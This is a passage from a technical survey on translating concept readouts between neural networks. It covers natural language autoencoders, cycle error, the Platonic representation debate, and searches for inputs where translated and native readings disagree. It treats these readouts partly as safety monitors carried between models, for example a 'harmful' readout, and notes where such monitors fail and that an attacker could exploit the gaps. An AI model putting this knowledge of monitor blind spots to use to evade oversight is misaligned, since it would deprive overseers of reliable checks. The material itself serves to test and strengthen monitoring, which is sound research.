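In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the second network's state with a written description. One copy of a language model turns an internal state into a few short fragments of English, and another copy turns the text back into a state. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy reconstruct the original state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the reconstructions recover about 60–80% of the variance in three Claude models.

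Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description might still be false, because the swap can also happen with words instead of numbers. For example, if the first copy wrote "the user is angry" whenever the prompt was in French, the second could learn to reconstruct a state for French from that phrase.

Two features of the training make such private codes less likely. Both copies first learn from summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty discourages the first copy from drifting from the summaries' style. These features keep the text readable and give it a sensible starting point, but they don't check whether each statement is true.

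Changing the description is a better test because it checks the description's meaning by its effect on behaviour, which a round trip never does. In one experiment, a model was writing a couplet, and the description of its state mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", reconstructed a state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld caution that even this shows only that the edit carries the relevant content, not that the original state was a plan or a belief.

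The same approach works for translations between networks. Researchers can change one concept in the source's state, translate the result, and check whether the receiver's readout for that concept changes by the right amount. In the earlier example, raising "harmful" would raise the readout for "urgent", which would expose the swap.

### Cycle error as an alarm on new inputs

Cycle error is more useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs than for proving that a translation is correct. For flagging, the return map should come from a separate least-squares fit without a cycle penalty, because an exact inverse of T would make the cycle error zero on every input.

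When the maps in the two directions are fitted separately, only the fraction ρ² of a feature comes back, and if the pseudoinverse is used, nothing comes back along a direction in which the fitting states never varied. An input that moves the source's state far in such a direction produces a large cycle error. Researchers could measure cycle errors on held-out data, choose a threshold that few of them exceed, and distrust the translated readout for any new input whose error is above it.

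The coloured digits show which errors this alarm would catch. Shape and colour are again 1 or −1, and the receiver's state contains only the shape. Shape and colour always match in the fitting data, so if the source's state contains both, the return map turns a receiver state r into (r, r). A red 1 has the source state (1, −1). If T averages shape and colour, it turns this state into 0, which the return map turns into (0, 0), giving a cycle error of about 1.4. The table shows the result for other translations that fit the matched images perfectly.

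| Source's state contains | Translation uses | Cycle error on a red 1 | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Shape | 2 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | Half of each | 1.4 | 1 |
| Shape and colour | Colour | 2 | 2 |
| Colour only | Colour | 0 | 2 |

In the first three rows, the alarm detects a combination of shape and colour that the fitting data lacked. But it doesn't show which translation is right, and the correct one has a larger cycle error than the one that averages the two features. An ordinary outlier test on the source's states would give much the same warning without a return map.

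In the last row, the alarm does not go off even though the readout is as wrong as it can be. The source's state is just "red", which was common in the fitting data and does not show that the digit has changed. The receiver cycle error is also zero, because the receiver's state is just "1". Each state is familiar on its own, so the conflict can be detected only by comparing the two networks on the same input.

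None of these studies measured cycle error and D together on shifted inputs, so we don't know how often real failures resemble the last row. The medical records used by Jha and colleagues would be a good place to find out, because some translations work there and others fail badly.

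## On which natural inputs do networks represent things differently?

Networks differ in how they represent many ordinary photographs and sentences, not only contrived inputs like the red 1. Researchers have begun to find these photographs and sentences by scoring each input separately.

### Scoring one input at a time

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, align a whole pool of models in one shared space. They pad the shorter states with zeros so that all states have the same length, and average the models' states into a template. They then rotate each model's states to match the template as closely as possible, average the rotated states into a new template, and repeat until it settles. The result is the barycentre, or centre of mass, of the pool. If T_p is the rotation for model p and the pool has N models, the agreement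 score of a new input x is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of models:

S(x) = 1/(N(N − 1)) × the sum over p ≠ q of cos( T_p f_p(x), T_q f_q(x) ).

Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet photographs and scored 5,000 others. For language models, they used six-word sentences and held out 300. To check the alignment, they took an input's state in one model and tested whether the nearest state in another model belonged to the same input. The table gives the range across the models in each pool.

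| Pool | Models | Nearest state is the right one (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets (one family of convolutional networks) | 5 | 98.8–99.6 | 0.02 |
| Self-supervised image models | 5 | 96.5–98.9 | 0.02 |
| Supervised image models of several designs | 21 | 64.4–86.7 | 0.02 |
| Language models | 12 | 54.8–97.3 | 0.33 |

Retrieval is a lenient test because the right state only has to be closer than the others. In the mixed pool of 21 image models, the coordinates of the shared space had an average correlation between models of only 0.35–0.53.

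An input's score is similar across different pools of networks. When convolutional networks differ in how they represent a photograph, transformers tend to differ too, but scores from untrained networks are largely unrelated. A low score therefore reflects something about the input and what networks learn, rather than one unusual model.

The score is also related to D, because the distance between two states limits D for a linear readout. If two aligned states have length 1 and cosine C, that distance is √(2 − 2C). If the readout's weights also have length 1, D is at most 0.2 when C is 0.98 and at most 1 when C is 0.5. High agreement therefore rules out a large D, but D can still be small when agreement is low.

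### What low-agreement inputs look like

Photographs with low scores tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual for their class. Scores are higher for photographs that are more typical of their category and for those that more models label the same way. Saha and colleagues think the low-scoring photographs look ambiguous even to people. But on a separate set of object photographs, scores were not significantly related to how easily people recognised, named or remembered the object, so human impressions may be a poor way to find low-scoring inputs.

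The highest-scoring sentences describe everyday scenes in simple words. The lowest-scoring include biomedical statements, sentence fragments and text written for search engines. Predictable sentences scored higher, as did sentences that evoke a mental image or someone's thoughts. But once the other properties were accounted for, each had a correlation below 0.2 with the score, which means it explains only a few per cent of the variation.

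Rarity in the training data probably also causes networks to represent inputs differently. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) treat a network's state as a sum of three things: the input's real attributes, distortions specific to the network, and noise from seeing too few examples. They found that language models and text embedding models agree more on common English words than on rare ones. The pattern suggests that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise.

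### Which features do networks share?

A per-input score doesn't show in what respect the networks differ. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied this with 162 image models and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension w gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might put high weights on animals and another on striped surfaces. They then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, and scored how universal dimension k of model m is:

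U(m, k) = 1/(M − 1) × the sum over other models m′ of cos²( w_{m,k}, w_{m′,π(k)} ),

where M is the number of models and π(k) is the matching dimension. After a correction for chance, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that every model has the dimension. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of the same model agree with each other only to about 0.84.

People then looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They saw no pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Among the most universal, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together with its appearance. The least universal dimensions varied mostly among photographs of the same category, as viewpoint, colour and texture do.

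This suggests that a readout for "animal" is more likely to still work after translation than one for a particular texture or viewing angle. Removing an unshared dimension damages the model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one, so a translation that loses the unshared dimensions loses a substantial part of the source's state.

### Does similarity on one dataset predict similarity on another?

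In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets by computing centered kernel alignment (CKA) for every pair of models on each dataset. CKA is 1 when two sets of states differ only by a rotation and overall scale. The values changed from dataset to dataset, but the ordering of model pairs was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.756 between two datasets' values. The values on two medical datasets and a set of aircraft photographs correlated less well with those on almost all the other datasets.

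The training objective mattered more than architecture or size. Self-supervised models, which learn without labels, had the most consistent relationships. Relationships between models trained on image–text pairs and models trained to classify were the least consistent.

A correlation of this kind ignores the overall level of similarity. If moving to medical images halved the similarity of every pair, the correlation would still be 1. The result can therefore help someone choose which of several networks to translate from, but they can't use it to judge whether the best available translation will be good enough on the new images.

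### The Platonic hypothesis and its evidence

Researchers disagree about whether these differences will disappear as networks improve. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that because pictures, text and other data all come from one underlying world, networks should converge on a shared statistical model of that world as they grow and learn from more data, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the proposal as saying that models are "recovering ever better representations of the actual world" outside the cave.

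The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each one, Huh and colleagues found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Saha and colleagues aligned image and language models in a shared space using only 800 captioned photographs. They then used this space to match new captions to the right photograph out of 200, succeeding in 54.0% of cases, compared with 52.5% for CLIP. When matching photographs to captions, they succeeded in 41.5% of cases, compared with 58.0% for CLIP.

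Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that the directions from one input to another are what networks share. After rotating one model's space onto another's, they compared steps such as the one from "cat" to "dog". The average cosine between matching steps was 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two image models and 0.49 for a language model and an image model. The cosines between the concepts' own states were lower, at 0.36, 0.41 and 0.25 respectively. Some of this gap probably comes from a constant offset between models, which cancels when one state is subtracted from another and which an affine translation would also remove. A bigger concern for translation is that steps between individual examples had cosines 0.18–0.28 lower than steps between concepts, whose states are averages over many examples.

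### What the critics found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when their states are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which picture and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and language ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart inputs are.

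Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbour even when no affine map translates one network's representations into the other's. Suppose one network places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, but an affine map fitted on the first two inputs would send the last one to 7 instead of 100. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the evidence for the hypothesis concerns one of the weakest kinds of agreement, while the hypothesis itself is about the strictest kind.

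The number of neighbours two models share also depends on how many candidates there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures. The overlap between image and language models among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of image models or pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35–62% in the larger collections. When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. So image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Richer captions only partly closed the gap.

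Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) later traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and overlap with an image model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone didn't explain the difference.

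This supports the trend but does not show full convergence. The overlap between image and language models reached a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which tests only the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

### What each side expects on unfamiliar inputs

Bosch and colleagues explain the agreement differently, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an organism perceives and acts on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and objective, and two networks should agree where these overlap. Most of the image models that researchers compare learned from photographs that people took, often sorted into categories that people named, so their similarity may come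 from a narrow choice of networks.

On the Platonic view, disagreement between two networks about an unusual input is a sign that at least one of them is still a poor model of the world, and better training should reduce the disagreement. On the Umwelt view, networks built for different purposes will keep differing in systematic ways that a tester could learn to anticipate. Bangachev and colleagues expect noise to grow as inputs get rarer, and they expect hardly any alignment far outside the training data.

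There is little evidence on such inputs. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on cluttered scenes with objects at odd angles, and the models' ranking by universality stayed largely the same (a correlation of 0.81), but the objects were still everyday ones. Unusual training seemed to matter. A network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, about half that of similar networks trained on varied objects. This fits the Umwelt view, though a defender of the Platonic view can reply that the face network saw too little of the world. The Platonic claim is about where networks are heading, so present disagreement can't refute it, and the claim gives little assurance about a translation in use now.

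In the result most relevant to translation, Saha and colleagues left a whole category of photographs out of the fitting data and then scored photographs from that category. The scores were largely uncorrelated with those they got when the category was included, so the rotations don't extend reliably to a missing category. We can't tell from this whether the networks represent the category differently, but a translation would be unreliable either way. Researchers who score unfamiliar inputs should therefore fit the scoring rotations on data that include such inputs, even if the translation being tested was fitted without them.

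### Using the scores to choose tests

A tester who has both networks and a readout can compute D on every available input, since D needs no labels. Agreement scores are useful when the receiver is unavailable or takes a lot of compute to run, when nobody has yet chosen the concepts, or when people have to judge which reading is right and can check only a few inputs.

The scores can help when the receiver can't be run only if disagreement among some networks predicts disagreement with another. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues tested this in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), using four image models and the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. They aligned three of the models much as Saha and colleagues did, and measured each picture's dispersion, the average distance of the models' states from the template. They then measured how far the fourth model's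 state was from the same template.

The correlation was 0.21–0.43, depending on which of the four models was left out. If the relationship is linear and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the 10% of pictures with the highest dispersion would lie about 0.4–0.75 standard deviations further out than average in the left-out model. Some of this correlation may arise because pictures with unusually long state vectors in every model tend to have large distances in all of them, a problem that cosine scores avoid.

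Even a modest signal can save a lot of checking. Suppose a translated readout fails on 100 of 100,000 photographs, and half of these failures are among the 5,000 photographs with the lowest agreement. Checking 1,000 photographs at random would find one failure on average, and checking 1,000 at random from the low scorers would find ten. The tester would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the overall failure rate. None of these studies measured D, so failures could be more or less concentrated than in this example.

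The scores also miss mistakes that the whole pool shares. If every network had learned colour instead of shape, they would all agree on the red 1. A ranking covers only collected inputs, so if the collection contains no red 1s, the tester has to synthesise one.

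## How can one search for inputs on which translated concepts disagree?

We can make a red 1 by hand because we already know that the translation confuses colour with shape. With real networks, nobody knows in advance which features a translation T has confused, so we have to search for them. Standard software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the disagreement score D, and the search can repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises D fastest.

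### The search step by step

Let G(x) = c(T(f_S(x))) − c(f_R(x)) be the signed gap between the two readings, so that D(x) = |G(x)|. The search changes only the input x and keeps T, the readout c and both networks fixed.

1. Choose a concept and a starting input, either a natural one with a small D or random noise.
2. Decide whether to raise G, which looks for false alarms in the translated reading, or to lower it, which looks for misses.
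3. Compute the gradient of G with respect to the input.
4. Move the input a small step in the chosen direction.
5. If the new input breaks a limit set in advance, such as a maximum change per pixel, move it back to the nearest permitted one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until D passes a threshold or the time runs out.

Step 2 is needed because D is 0 on a matched image, where it has no single uphill direction. For a linear readout with weights w and an affine T with matrix M, the gradient in step 3 is

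J_Sᵀ Mᵀ w − J_Rᵀ w,

where J_S and J_R record how much each number in the source's and the receiver's state changes with each number in the input. Following the gradient raises the translated reading and lowers the receiver's own.

In the coloured digits example, suppose T uses only the colour k, while the receiver's state contains only the shape s. On a scale from 0 to 1, the translated reading is (1 + k)/2 and the receiver's own is (1 + s)/2, so D = |k − s|/2. The search starts from a faint green 1 with s = k = 0.6. The fastest way to lower G is to raise s and lower k by equal amounts. A step of length 0.2 leads to s = 0.74 and k = 0.46, so D = 0.14. A step of the same length that changed only colour would give D = 0.1, and one that changed s and k equally in the same direction would leave D at 0. If s and k must stay between −1 and 1, further steps end at s = 1 and k = −1, which is the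 red 1. Raising G instead leads to the green 0.

### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this kind of search to find out which image classifiers see most like people. Good classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary test images, so the researchers synthesised images on which two classifiers disagreed and asked people what they saw. For classifiers A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the controversiality score of an image is

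min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being in the image. The score is high only if A sees a 7 and no 3 while B sees a 3 and no 7. If the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.7, just under the 0.75 that the researchers aimed for. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of a smoothed version of the score.

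The first experiment compared nine digit classifiers on 720 synthetic images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each image contained each digit, and each classifier's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings. The highest score went to a generative classifier, which models what images of each digit look like instead of only learning to tell the digits apart. Images synthesized to make it disagree with a standard classifier were almost always readable digits, and people's judgments matched the generative classifier's. When the images were synthesized to make two standard classifiers disagree, people usually couldn't see a digit at all. Yet on ordinary test digits, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative one.

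The second experiment compared seven classifiers of small colour photographs, using 420 synthetic images and 60 natural ones. Thirty people rated these images, and another 30 rated a new batch. A hybrid classifier, trained partly as a generative model, predicted people's ratings best. In both experiments, every classifier predicted a person's ratings worse than the average of the other people's ratings did.

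The search for controversial stimuli doesn't require correct labels. If two classifiers give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, so people only have to judge the finished images. An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies, so finding one depends on knowing the correct label. Since nobody can check the label at every step, attackers usually assume that a tiny change doesn't alter it. A larger change might turn a 3 into a real 7, and 7 would then be the correct classification. The search for controversial stimuli doesn't need this assumption, so the changes can be any size.

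Adversarial examples are also a poor way to find disagreement, because they may fool both networks in the same way. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digit images made the networks under test disagree. Similarly, an attack that makes both the translated state and the receiver's own state look harmful leaves D unchanged.

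D needs no labels either, but a large D isn't always a contradiction. A linear readout has no upper limit, so the two readings might be 50 and 40 when the alarm threshold is 5, and both would set off the alarm. If the readout runs from 0 to 1, a tester can borrow the idea of the controversiality score and maximise

min{ c(T(f_S(x))), 1 − c(f_R(x)) },

which is high only if the translated state clearly shows the concept and the receiver's own state clearly doesn't.

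### Keeping the search among plausible inputs

An unconstrained search tends to find images that mean nothing to people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on 18 image networks. Each network confidently assigns a vast region of the input space to a concept such as "cat", including images that look like noise to us. A disagreement over noise is little evidence of how the concepts compare on the inputs a monitor will normally receive, though an attacker could still exploit it.

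The most common limit restricts how much any pixel value may change from a natural starting image. If the limit is 4 brightness levels out of 255, the result looks the same as the original. Turning a background from green to red changes some values by the full 255 levels, so a search with this limit could never produce a proper red 1. A tight limit tests whether tiny changes disrupt the networks, but it can miss a translation that confuses two concepts.

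A generative model allows larger changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs. For each image, 128 numbers controlled the details and two set the mixture of categories. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per round, moved the search towards the better ones, and stopped after at most 500 rounds. It needed no gradients, so the method also works on networks available only through an online service, as long as the service returns probabilities.

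In one study, researchers made 1,008 images for the six possible pairs of four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Ten people sorted each image into one of the two categories that the pair of classifiers had chosen. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0–86.8% of the time, but the classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time.

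No classifier agreed with people much more often than the others did, whereas in simulations a classifier that shared people's categories scored 85.5–87.9%. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because every choice a person made agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers in the pair. Reznik and colleagues also tested each classifier on images made for the other pairs, where agreement with people was 64.6–72.0%. Images made to target a classifier therefore exaggerate how often it differs from people, though a real difference remains.

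The same control would work for translations. Because the search maximises D, the average D over the inputs it finds does not measure how often D is large. A tester can reuse those inputs on translations fitted with other data or from other source networks. If D is large only for the targeted translation, the weakness is specific to that translation.

A generator can also miss some kinds of input. If it were trained only on matched coloured digits, it would be unlikely to produce a red 1. It should therefore be trained on broader data than was used to fit T, or have separate controls for features such as colour and shape.

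### Searching in text

Gradient ascent does not work directly on text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A tester also can't make an invisible change, because readers notice any altered word. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) adapted controversial stimuli to eight-word sentences and nine language models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2.

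One method selected pairs of natural sentences from a large collection so that two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely. The other started from a natural sentence and replaced one word at a time. Each step searched 29,157 words for the replacement that most reduced the sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as likely as the original under the other. The search stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. For example, it changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is at least as likely as the original according to ELECTRA but much less likely according to GPT-2.

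The researchers then asked 100 people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across. The nine models showed no significant differences in how well they predicted people's answers for random pairs of natural sentences, but showed many for controversial pairs, where GPT-2 did best overall. The synthetic sentences also exposed errors in every model. People generally preferred the natural sentence to an altered version, even when the model rated the altered one at least as likely.

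A tester could search for large values of D by making word replacements that raise it, using a third language model to reject sentences less likely than the original. People should still check the results, since every model in this experiment accepted some sentences that people rejected. The tester can also use the gradient to choose which words to try first, as long as they then measure the real D for each one.

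What a search finds depends on the kind of disagreement it looks for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for places in chatbot replies where two models' next-token predictions differed most, relative to how uncertain the models were. It found mostly low-level differences, and no interesting differences in behaviour. A search on D ignores differences in wording unless they affect the chosen concept.

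### Searching for different internal geometry

The searches above compare what networks say about an input. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared internal states instead. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks or data, and looked for sets of faces on which the networks disagreed about which faces were alike. Their method is a form of Bayesian experimental design, which chooses the experiment expected to distinguish best between competing explanations. It maximises

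U = the sum over networks m of p(m) · f( ψ(m, m) − the largest ψ(m, m′) over rivals m′ ).

Here p(m) is the prior probability that network m is the best model of human judgement, and ψ(m, m′) measures how well m′ predicts the distances between faces inside m. For ψ(m, m), a second copy of m, trained from different starting weights, makes the prediction. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) makes the search concentrate on networks that are still hard to tell apart. Raising a network's lead over its best rival from −0.1 to 0 adds 1.72 to its term, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.63.

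The search kept the inputs plausible by changing only a face's shape and texture in a 3D face model, within two standard deviations of the average on each dimension. Ninety people, 30 for each set of faces, then arranged pairs of faces from identical to maximally different. No network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others on random faces or on faces chosen to cover a range of distances. On the controversial faces, one network did, the one trained to recover the 3D description of a face from its picture. But it had an advantage, because it had learned from faces made by the same 3D model as the test faces.

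The method can also compare networks after researchers have fitted weights to their features, which brings it close to a search on translations. A tester could look for inputs on which two translations T₁ and T₂ disagree by maximising

| c(T₁(f_S(x))) − c(T₂(f_S(x))) |.

Searching for inputs on which two translations disagree doesn't require running the receiver, which helps if the receiver takes a lot of compute to run or is no longer available. On the coloured digits, a translation that uses shape and one that uses colour disagree most on the red 1 and the green 0. The two translations have to come from different fitting methods or different data, since otherwise they may make the same mistake.

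### Differential testing

Software engineers have long used a similar technique called differential testing. They give the same input to several programs that do the same job, such as C compilers, and look for different outputs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. Their search starts from an input that all the networks place in the same class, picks one network j at random, and maximises

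(the sum over the other networks k of F_k(x)) − λ₁ F_j(x) + λ₂ n(x),

where F_k(x) is network k's confidence in the original class, and n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The neuron term stops the search from finding the same flaw repeatedly. In one run on digits, a stronger neuron term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but made the images more varied. A search on D would benefit from something similar, since a thousand red 1s reveal no more than a few.

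Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on digits, photographs, driving, and the detection of malicious PDFs and Android apps. Simple rules kept the inputs realistic, such as allowing the search to darken or brighten a whole image or cover part of it with a rectangle. Darkening one road photograph made a driving network steer right, into a guard rail, instead of left. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements.

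Disagreements were harder to find between nearly identical networks. When two digit classifiers differed by 10,000 of their 60,000 training images, the search took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement. The average rose to 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and when they differed by one, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. Testing a monitor carried from one version of a language model to the next may require a similarly long search.

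Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed a successor that needs only the networks' outputs. It searches the inputs of an image generator with a genetic algorithm that rewards disagreement and variety separately. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier tool in the same time.

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that a disagreement does not show which system is wrong. Pei and colleagues let the majority decide, but a single source and receiver have no majority. Translating several source networks into the same receiver would provide one, though that majority could be wrong if every translation learned from the same flawed data. Like agreement scores, differential testing misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely for independently built networks, but these networks often learn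 from the same data.

### Agreement over the whole input space

A search finds individual disagreements but doesn't estimate how common they are. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, propose measuring agreement between two classifiers A and B over the whole input space as well as on the data:

agreement under Q = the probability that A(x) = B(x) when x is drawn from Q.

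In the distributional version, Q is the population the data came from, and the estimate comes from a held-out test set. In the geometric version, Q is uniform over the range of each input feature, so common and rare combinations count equally. In one artificial example, two classifiers were both 94% accurate on the test data but agreed on only 45% of the input space.

Santos and colleagues compared a full decision tree with a pruned one on each of 92 datasets. They measured how often the two trees agreed on the test data and, to estimate agreement over the whole input space, on 1,000 uniformly random points. On several datasets, agreement was above 0.8 on the test data but below 0.3 over the whole space. This comparison may be more extreme than it sounds, because they always chose the strongest pruning in a sequence that ends with a single leaf, which gives every input the same answer. If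 90% of the data belong to one class, a tree that always predicts that class agrees with an accurate tree on about 90% of the data.

High agreement over the whole space doesn't guarantee high agreement on the data either. In another of their examples, two classifiers agreed on 95% of the space, but their accuracy differed by 12 percentage points because many test points lay in the other 5%. A tester therefore needs to measure agreement both over the whole space and on the data.

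For the colour network and the shape network, agreement is about 100% on the matched images but 10% over all 100 combinations of digit and colour. Uniform sampling reveals this disagreement because we sampled shapes and colours rather than individual pixels. Uniformly random pixels would almost always look like noise, so for photographs a tester would have to sample the inputs of a generator. Uniform sampling, like any random sampling, is also poor at finding rare failures.

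### Working out why the readings differ

When a search finds an input with a large D, there are three likely explanations, each requiring a different repair. The networks may represent different concepts, so that the source's state lacks what the receiver's readout measures. Both networks may represent the concept, but T fails to translate it. Or T may have produced a state that the receiver never normally has.

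All three checks need more inputs of the same kind as the one the search found. Methods for comparing image generators can help find them. *PromptSplit* (2026) identifies categories of prompts to which two generative models respond differently. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives a language model a list of prompts for which only the first generator's images contain some attribute, and a list for which this difference is absent, then asks how the lists differ. A tester could do the same with inputs with high and low values of D, then collect or synthesise more inputs that fit the description of the high-D list.

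The following controls distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Fresh probe on the source | T refitted with the new inputs | Detector on translated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source lacks the concept | Fails | D stays high | Usually no alarm |
| T misses a concept that both networks hold | Succeeds | D falls | Usually no alarm |
| The translated state is abnormal | May succeed | D falls if the refit produces normal states | Alarm |

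The tester should start with the detector, which is trained, as in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, to distinguish the receiver's ordinary states from states caused by unrelated inputs. The tester applies it to both the translated state and the receiver's own state on the new input. If it flags only the translated state, that suggests a fault in T. If it also flags the receiver's own state, the input is unusual for the receiver too, so the receiver's reading is a doubtful standard for judging the translation.

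The tester trains the fresh probe to predict the receiver's own readings from the source's states, which requires no human labels. The training data must include the new kind of input, and the tester must measure the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs, because a linear probe trained on 100 inputs with states of 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels. If a linear probe fails but a more flexible one succeeds, the source holds the concept in a form that an affine T can't translate.

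To refit T, the tester also needs to hold out some inputs and fit on many new ones, since a penalty on large weights can cancel the effect of a few. If D falls on the held-out inputs, the problem was in the original fitting data. The tester should then run the search again on the new T, because fixing one confusion may leave others.

Suppose the search on the coloured digits has found the red 1, and the tester has made many more digits with random colours. If the source's state contains only colour, a red 0 and a red 1 produce nearly the same state, and a fresh probe can only guess between them. Refitting T then makes it give 0.5 for every image, so D is 0.5 everywhere. This is lower than D was on the red 1, but T's output now gives no information about the digit. If the source's state contains both shape and colour, the probe can detect the shape, and refitting T brings D down to 0.

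### Has anyone searched on translated concepts?

No published experiment appears to have run this search on a translated concept. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) is partly similar. It uses gradients to find inputs that change a concept readout or break a rule linking concepts to labels, but it works within a single network, without a translation. The experiment with faces searched for differences between networks' internal states but had no readouts for individual concepts. The other searches compared outputs.

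All the parts of this search exist, and the coloured digits would make an easy first test because we already know what the search should find. Language models would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues' maps between two Gemma-2 models failed to transfer steering vectors for Czech, so a search on a Czech readout should find large values of D quickly. The fresh probe and the refit could then help determine whether the failure came from the fitting data or the models.

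## Do the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs, and does robust training help?

A fresh probe can show that the source network lacks a concept, but someone has to choose the concept first. Another method is to look for any differences between inputs that the source ignores and check whether the receiver ignores them too. If the receiver doesn't, no translation from the source can match the receiver on all of those inputs.

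### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Every network discards some information. Two different inputs are identically represented inputs for a network if they produce nearly the same internal state at some layer. For example, the colour network represents a red 0 and a red 1 identically in this sense.

Suppose x and x′ have the same source state. Any translation T then gives them the same translated state, so the readout gives them the same score. If the receiver's own readings of x and x′ differ by Δ, then

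D(x) + D(x′) ≥ Δ,

and D must be at least Δ/2 on one of them. This holds however flexible T is and however much data we use to fit it. If the receiver reads the red 0 as −1 and the red 1 as 1, Δ is 2. A T that relies on colour has D = 0 on the red 0 and D = 2 on the red 1, while a T that returns 0 for both has D = 1 on each.

The inequality also holds in the reverse case, where the receiver gives x and x′ the same state but the translated readings differ by Δ. This mismatch is easier to repair because the source has kept a difference that the receiver ignores, and fitting T on more varied data can make T ignore it too.

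To synthesise identically represented inputs, researchers take an ordinary input x, start a second input x′ from random noise, and change x′ by gradient descent to minimise

‖ f(x′) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ f(x) ‖.

The network f stays fixed. The resulting x′ often looks nothing like x, because the search does not have to reproduce anything that f ignores.

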